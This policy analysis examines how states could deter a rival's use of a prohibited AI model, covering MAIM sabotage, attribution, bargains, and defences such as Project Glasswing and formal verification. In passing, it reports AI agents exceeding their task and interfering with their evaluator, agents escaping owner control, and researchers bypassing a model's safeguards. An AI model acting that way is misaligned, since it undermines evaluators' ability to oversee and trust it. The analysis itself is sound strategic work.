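The best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers aims to stop a model from being built. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to sabotage any rival project that seems about to make its owner dominant. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would start with covert interference and could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Every step except the last is deterrence by denial, because it is meant to make the rival's project fail.

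Critics have mostly questioned whether states could see enough to know when to act. The fullest version of this objection is AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold. Arnold argues that spies can count chips and data centres, but that better algorithms may matter as much and are harder to observe. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials. Progress may also come in sudden jumps, at many separate laboratories. Spying to monitor a rival's work is hard to distinguish from spying to steal it, so monitoring could raise tensions. A government could miss a real breakthrough, or it could see a rival buying chips for a national cloud service, conclude that the rival was pursuing superintelligence, and attack.

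MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but they need inspections to know when to sabotage. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI programmes, which slowed the programmes but didn't stop them.

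The threat of sabotage may also give a determined state little reason to stop. According to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that the threat lacks the clear red line that supports nuclear deterrence.

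*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that most of these dangers come from the race itself. States that can't see what a rival is doing may panic and attack whether or not anyone has adopted MAIM, and talks about red lines would make that less likely. The paper adds that vague red lines can deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that line is. A state that ignored the threat would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down.

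The reply about the race is fair, but it doesn't show that states could aim their threats well. Barnett and Scher point out that this would require a narrow range of security at AI projects, strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the deterrence argument, assuming the United States is in the lead. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

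### What changes once the model exists

Sabotaging the data centre after training doesn't remove copies of the model stored elsewhere, so the original threat mostly no longer applies. But the clearest red line that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs develops the next generation without human help. This is a use of a finished model, so the sabotage proposal still applies to the most dangerous use after training, provided that other states can detect that use.

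For other uses, the responding states first have to decide what to forbid. A ban on any use of the prohibited model is simple to state, but enforcing it requires proving which model was used. A ban on an effect, such as shutting down a hospital's computers, only requires finding out who was responsible. But it leaves the violator free to do anything that has no visible effect. The violator can also approach the forbidden effect in small steps, none of which seems worth a confrontation.

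Punishing use also requires identifying who acted. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations can stay covert, which undermines threats of retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make attacks harder to trace. By contrast, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because fear of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who would carry it out.

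The violator's lead could partly offset the difficulty of attributing an attack. If only one state is known to have a model that can carry out a certain attack, the attack is evidence against that state. This evidence weakens as others catch up. With five equally capable suspects and no other clues, each has a 20% chance of being responsible, which is far too low to justify a heavy penalty. A state that has kept its model secret may not be suspected at all.

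AI agents also make deterrence harder because they can do things that nobody ordered. Wagman cites an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. A violator could claim that its agents launched an attack without orders, and the claim might be true. Other states could announce in advance that they will hold the owner responsible whatever its orders were. That would give the owner a reason to control its agents, but the threat of sanctions will not deter an agent that has escaped its owner's control.

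Finally, the violator must believe that the penalty will be carried out. Brundage recommends a range of responses, each with a stated trigger. These include ending chip exports, switching off hardware remotely, imposing tariffs, financial restrictions or embargoes and, in extreme cases, taking military action. A single enormous threat is less believable because the states making it would also suffer if they carried it out.

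Deterring a violator from using its model involves promising not to punish it if it keeps within the limits set on use. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. A violator would remember this when other states offered it rewards for restraint, and might doubt that they would keep their word.

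### Three uses compared

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how quickly the necessary penalty grows when a use is hard to see.

| Use | Gain | Chance of identification | Penalty must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid | 10 | 1 in 2 | 20 |
| Quiet espionage | 10 | 1 in 20 | 200 |
| AI research inside a closed site | 100 | 1 in 50 | 5,000 |

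If the available sanctions are worth 60 in total, they deter only the cyberattack.

A blackout is visible within seconds, and most governments would agree that causing one deliberately is a hostile act. Investigators can examine the damaged systems and compare the methods with earlier attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja note that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, although nobody has said exactly which attacks would bring retaliation. Deterrence could explain this, but rivals may also have lacked the ability to carry out such an attack, or been saving it for a war.

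Espionage is harder to deter, partly because every large state does it. A government that threatened heavy sanctions over intercepted messages would be condemning its own intelligence service, and the violator would know that. If the model has broken a cipher, the victim may never learn of the spying and so never punish it. Other states could set a narrower limit, for example on intrusions into the systems that control nuclear weapons. Better encryption would protect them from other spying more reliably than threats would.

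AI research inside a closed site harms no one outside it and may have no visible effect until the successor model is finished. It also looks like lawful work. MIRI expects models' help to AI researchers to grow smoothly, so the research may not become automated on any particular day. MIRI also objects that fully automated research is about the latest possible red line, with little distance between acceptable software development and a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between the start of such research and superintelligence. That would be enough time for other states to respond if they noticed the start, but they are less likely to notice it than any later stage.

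The violator could also gain the most from using the model for AI research, because success would give it a better model for every later use, which a successful cyberattack would not. The penalty may come too late, since other states may discover the research only after the better model exists, and would then have to punish a stronger opponent than the one they threatened.

Whistleblowers could make identification much more likely. If enough people know about the project that it has a 40% chance of being exposed within a year, the penalty needed for deterrence falls from 5,000 to 250. That is still more than four times the penalty that sanctions could impose in this example.

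Other states would probably do better to forbid something they can see. MIRI recommends moving red lines earlier, to the making of advanced chips and their concentration in data centres. After a violation, the equivalent rule would require the violator to register every large cluster and open it to audits. If other states then found an unregistered cluster of 10,000 chips, they could impose the penalty without proving what had run on it. The rule would miss very small clusters, but those couldn't support automated research on the scale of a leading laboratory.

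### A bargain before the model is used

Other states can also negotiate before the violator starts to rely on its model. If they learn that the violator will be ready to use the model widely within, say, two years, they can accept this, threaten the violator, or seek an agreement on how it may use the model.

Accepting the model avoids a conflict and has precedents. For example, the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union when the Soviets acquired nuclear weapons. But acceptance lets the violator alone decide how much testing is enough and what to use the model for. Sanctions and sabotage don't need the violator's consent, but they tend to delay a determined state rather than stop it, and each failure creates pressure to try something more violent.

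At a minimum, the violator would have to promise not to use the model until it had shown that the model reliably does what its operators intend, and both sides would have to agree on which uses are allowed. The promise may be easier to obtain, since the violator does not want to lose control of its own model, but there is no accepted way to prove such reliability. Medical research and clean energy would be fairly uncontroversial uses. Physics is more difficult, because the same research could lead to new weapons, and even a system for deflecting asteroids could have military uses. The agreement would also have to cover advice from the model that officials follow inside their own ministries, because the violator could benefit from that advice without releasing any of the model's outputs.

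Wagman proposes that governments agree on warning signs, and the steps each one triggers, well before the dangerous ability is reached. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or an unusual increase in the use of chips. If a prohibited model already exists, the same approach could limit the violator's progress towards a successor.

A promise to limit a model's use is only as reliable as the means of checking it. At declared sites, inspectors could audit a sample of the model's work, or the chips could require keys from both sides to run certain jobs. The two sides could also build the limits into the model. Delaney suggests that the United States could reassure China by training its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor AI that lacks the same rule. That would be weak protection against a violator with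 its own copy of the weights, because fine-tuning can cheaply remove such refusals.

The most serious objection to a bargain is that it rewards the violation. A state that broke the agreement would keep its model, gain some legitimacy and perhaps receive benefits for good behaviour, while states that complied would get nothing comparable. The other states could reduce this problem by asking for a large concession in return, such as the surrender of most of the violator's chips. But if they ask for too much, the violator will prefer to keep the model secret. A bargain therefore makes most sense when the model is already known to exist and the alternative is a confrontation that nobody expects to win.

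### Whether the model could weaken the threat

All these threats work only if the responding states can still hurt the violator. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent them from striking at all. A threat of sabotage would then fail in the case it was meant for. A less powerful model could also weaken these threats by finding malware that rivals had planted in the violator's networks or by helping the violator's industry replace embargoed goods.

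Nuclear retaliation would be the hardest threat to escape. James Fearon, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, thinks that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable against a state that has deployed its nuclear forces well. The attacker would need an enormous number of things to go right on the first attempt, without a realistic test beforehand. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, make random choices that no computer can predict, or, if the attacker's missile defences became too good, smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country.

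Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less certain but also doubt that AI would easily disable such weapons, which rely on fairly simple technology. They worry more that a state afraid for its arsenal might let more officers order a launch, or might build a system that fires automatically. Either would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

Nuclear threats deter only acts serious enough to make the threat believable. As Goldstein and Salib point out, the American arsenal didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans would not risk their own cities to defend it. Hardly anyone would believe a nuclear threat over espionage or a secret research project. If the violator had nuclear weapons, other states also couldn't safely invade it to shut the project down. That leaves economic sanctions and sabotage to deter ordinary uses of the model,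 and these are also the threats that a capable model could most plausibly weaken.

Governments' beliefs may matter more than the model's actual capabilities. Mueller stresses that leaders act on their expectations. Other states may attack while they still can if they wrongly think the violator is about to become invulnerable, and a violator that wrongly thinks it is already invulnerable may ignore a threat they intend to carry out.

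Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while keeping the ability to retaliate for hostile acts. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would leave no single moment worth starting a war over. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict through resilience and countermeasures, without trying to slow AI down. Both approaches are better suited than MAIM to deterring the use of a finished model, because they don't depend on stopping the model before it is finished. They would do little about research inside a closed site, because that research is not an attack on anyone.

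### What theory cannot show without cases

No state has yet faced a threat over its use of a prohibited model, so the values in the formula remain guesses. Delaney's percentages are one person's judgements, and MIRI acknowledges that there have been few tabletop exercises. Even after a long period without attacks, it would be hard to tell whether deterrence had worked or the violator had never meant to attack.

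Researchers could improve the estimate of p by staging attacks on a test network, some with a restricted model and some without, and recording how often independent investigators identified the right team. They could not measure G or P this way, because both depend on what a particular government wants and fears, and that government has good reason to mislead others about it.

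## Strengthening society's defences after the model exists

Other states can strengthen their defences without finding the violator's chips, winning its consent or even being sure that its model exists, because a repaired program resists an attack no matter who launches it. A threat, by contrast, deters a violator only if other states can find out what it did. In the formula for total harm, better defences lower h, the harm each copy does in a day.

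*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) is an early statement of the general idea. Controlling which AI systems exist and who has them gets harder as more developers become able to build them, so the paper urges governments also to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. They can help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or recover from it. The paper describes a cycle in which society assesses the risks and then the possible responses, carries out the best ones and measures whether they worked. The paper calls a society resilient if it can keep repeating this cycle, and warns that the speed of AI progress makes this unusually hard.

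### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it publicly, so that they had time to repair their software. Anthropic (2026) said that such models could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

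About 50 organisations took part at first, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company invited about 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

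Finding flaws was the easy part. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a Firefox bug that automated testing tools had missed for years.

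Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The table gives the count that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November, which covers flaws of every severity and includes findings from other Claude models.

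| Stage | Open-source flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, mostly without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws they knew about. Even a patched flaw stays dangerous on any computer whose owner hasn't installed the update.

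The backlog was also growing. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) cited earlier figures of 26,153 candidates and 421 patches. Over roughly two months, then, the models found about 11,800 more candidates while maintainers patched 208 more flaws. At that pace, patching everything already reported would take more than three years. Patching may speed up, since many reports were recent and maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

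Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that the figures were inconsistent. Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 fixed flaws while its dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. If the partners' flaws were overrated to the same degree, only about 5,600 of their 10,000 would be high or critical. Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release.

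Repair was probably faster overall than the open-source count suggests. Companies can fix their own code without waiting for volunteers, and Anthropic's customers used an older public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The May update doesn't include the number of the partners' 10,000 flaws that had been fixed.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, though it had at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model but passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other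 developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

Defenders lost more of their advantage in August, when Z.ai introduced its open-weight model GLM-5.3. Z.ai also tried to give defenders a head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company let selected security partners use the model first and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

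The first Glasswing partners therefore had a head start of about four and a half months, and those who joined in June had less than three. When Anthropic announced the June expansion, it predicted that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months. However, a single model with downloadable weights was enough to end the head start.

### The Firefox test

Publishing a security fix can help attackers. Mozilla puts fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships them to users, and anyone who understands a fix can work out what was wrong. Security specialists call this delay the "patch gap".

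In October 2026 Ament and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI and found that it could use this gap. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 of computing power each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer, including saved passwords. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that these six were the only releases current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took the model between 12 and 48 hours, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report on the test.

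The six successes weren't independent. According to the Russian report, every attack also needed the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI warned the company. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending, though a better model might succeed.

Firefox was also one of the programs that Mythos Preview had searched most thoroughly. Five months after Mozilla fixed those 271 flaws, a model that anyone can download found another way to break into the browser. The earlier search may have missed the flaw, or Mozilla may have introduced it since. Either way, defenders would have to keep searching as long as they keep changing the program.

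A violator can use every published fix as a hint about the flaw it repairs. Developers can reduce this danger by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them, and by not publishing several fixes at once for flaws that an attacker could combine.

### Why hurrying has a price

The number of software flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use by attackers also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws that need urgent patching hasn't grown much, so the danger has probably grown less than the total count.

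Organisations are spending heavily to fix the flaws that AI models find. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to help with this work, according to Tech Times UK's *Bank of America Hires 1,000 Extra Staff* (2026). Few organisations could do the same, and in *‘What the hell is going on?’* (2026), Geller expects businesses to struggle with ageing systems that were not designed for present threats.

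A hurried repair can also break the system it is meant to protect. Within six days in November, Microsoft 365 failed for almost 24 hours, American aviation authorities stopped all flights for more than four hours, customers of two large banks couldn't reach their money, and the NSA's classified network went down. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report from anonymous sources that the banks and the agency blamed the outages on hasty patches for flaws that AI had found. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also connects some of the failures to such patches.

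The official explanations are more ordinary. Microsoft traced its failure to a bug in a July update, and the transport secretary blamed a contractor who was replacing copper wiring. So patching may explain some of the outages but not all. Still, most happened while someone was changing or repairing something, so a government that tried to update a whole country's systems within weeks of discovering a prohibited model could cause outages of its own.

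### Proofs and new encryption

Some defences take longer to prepare but don't depend on finding every flaw before the violator does. One is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a particular property. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude had to patch bugs in some of them first. For comparison, people had needed 20 person-years to verify one operating system kernel, seL4.

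A correct proof holds however capable the attacker's model is, so proofs are especially useful against a violator whose model is better than anyone else's. But a proof covers only the property it states. One of the October proofs shows that test programs built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error if they run as a single thread and their input stays below a set size. It doesn't protect against a stolen password or a fault in the chip. And 123 libraries are a small part of the software a country depends on.

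Changing encryption takes longer still. The American standards agency NIST began looking for encryption that could resist quantum computers in 2016 and published the first standards for it in August 2024. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to list by 2028 the systems they need to change, convert the most important by 2031 and finish by 2035. It set those dates before AI models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use.

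Nobody has proved that the new encryption is unbreakable, either. Its security depends on mathematical problems that researchers believe are hard, and the lattice attack that Anthropic published in November weakened one of those beliefs. The panel that reviewed the attack still advised continuing the move to the new encryption, and NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. A cautious organisation can encrypt its messages with an old and a new system together, so that a violator would have to break both.

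Suppose again that other states become confident on day 45 that a 120-day training run is under way. Defenders then have 75 days to prepare before the model exists.

| Defence | Time needed | Possible in 75 days? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write a patch for one serious open-source flaw | Two weeks on average | Yes |
| Patch every open-source flaw that Anthropic had reported by November | More than three years at the autumn pace | No |
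| Verify a kernel like seL4 by hand | 20 person-years | Not with a realistic team |
| Replace a country's encryption | About ten years on the British timetable | Only in a few vital systems |

The other states might have more time to strengthen their defences if the violator needed months to prepare attacks using its model, or none if they discovered the model only through its first attack. Most of the defensive work would therefore have to begin before anyone knew of a violation.

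### Defending without the violator's model

In Project Glasswing, the defenders had the dangerous model and most attackers didn't. After a violation, attackers would have the model and defenders wouldn't, so defenders couldn't run it to see which flaws it can find. The first step of the adaptation cycle, assessing the risk, would be guesswork.

The Firefox figures give a rough idea of how much defenders would miss if they used only permitted models. Claude Opus 4.6 found fewer than 27 flaws, and two releases later Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find more than ten times as many, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. If the violator's model were that far ahead of the permitted ones, defenders could work for months and still miss most of the flaws it could exploit.

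Mozilla is more optimistic. Its *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Mythos Preview found no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Developers build programs like Firefox in separate parts so that people can understand them, and Mozilla doubts that future models will find flaws that humans can't understand. If that is right, defenders with permitted models and good experts could find the same flaws as the violator, only more slowly.

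The permitted models might also be quite strong. Under the MIRI draft, an agreement that took effect today would leave defenders with GLM-5.3 and its closed rivals. Defenders could use these models to check new code before release, write patches, watch networks for intruders and rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. Several useful measures don't need a strong model, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login or keeping detailed logs.

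Defenders can also make an attack depend on several flaws at once. A browser, for example, runs each web page in a restricted compartment, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the page and another to escape. Suppose each of k layers has n flaws that the violator could use, and defenders independently fix each flaw with probability s. The attack remains possible with probability

(1 − s^n)^k.

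If each layer of defence has 20 flaws and defenders have a 90% chance of fixing each one, an attacker can still get through a single layer 88% of the time and through three layers 68% of the time. If the chance of fixing each flaw rises to 99%, those figures fall to 18% and 0.6%. Layers therefore help most when defenders have already removed nearly all the flaws, which is a reason to keep fixing them after the easy ones are gone. These figures assume that flaws are independent, but real ones aren't. If permitted models can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, it may survive in every layer.

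Other states could ask the violator for a list of the flaws its model has found, perhaps as part of a bargain over the model's use. They could check that each listed flaw was real, but not whether the violator had kept the most useful ones for itself.

### Whether defence can keep up

Scher and colleagues welcome better defences but consider them insufficient. They expect AI to enable some cheap attacks that are infeasibly hard to defend against, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defence would eventually win, as it might with software, they expect a period when AI can attack systems that nobody has hardened yet. They also say superintelligence could produce new kinds of weapon.

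Glasswing supports the prediction about software. When GLM-5.3 arrived, maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had found. The disagreement is mainly about how long flaws stay unpatched and how much damage attackers can do in that time.

Mozilla makes the best case for the defenders. As long as some flaws take too much work to find, an attacker who can spend months searching for just one has the advantage. When searching becomes easy, a program's owner can find and remove the same flaws. Schneier (2026) agrees in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, provided defenders can patch quickly and get the patches to users. Mozilla can do this better than most organisations because browsers update themselves. A hospital that has to test every update before installing it on a scanner can't move as fast, and a violator would presumably attack the hospital.

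The value of a defence also depends on what it is meant to prevent. MIRI wants to prevent human extinction, and a defence that fails once may be worthless for that purpose. But a defence that halves the harm from ordinary attacks is worth having, especially if other states have also taken away most of the violator's chips.

Biological threats are harder to defend against, because protecting people takes longer than patching software. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. In 2021 the G7 countries set a goal of 100 days, but much of the groundwork was still missing at the start of 2026. In August 2025 the American health department had cancelled 22 vaccine projects based on mRNA, the fastest method so far. The World Health Organization's members had adopted a pandemic agreement that May, but it couldn't take effect until they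 agreed on how to share samples of dangerous microbes. Many companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences, which could stop a small group but not a state that makes its own DNA.

The best reply to MIRI is that some biological defences work without knowing which disease is coming. Clean indoor air, good masks and early detection in waste water would slow almost any airborne infection. Suppose a new disease has infected 100 people by the time doctors notice it. If cases double every 5 days, there will be about 100 million after 100 days, so even a vaccine that met the G7 goal would come too late for many people. If these measures stretch the doubling time to 20 days, there will be about 3,200 cases after 100 days, and about 8 million even after 326 days, the time the first Covid-19 vaccine took. Slowing the disease would therefore save more people than speeding up the vaccine,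 but governments would have to install the filters and stockpile the masks before they knew that a violator had a dangerous model.
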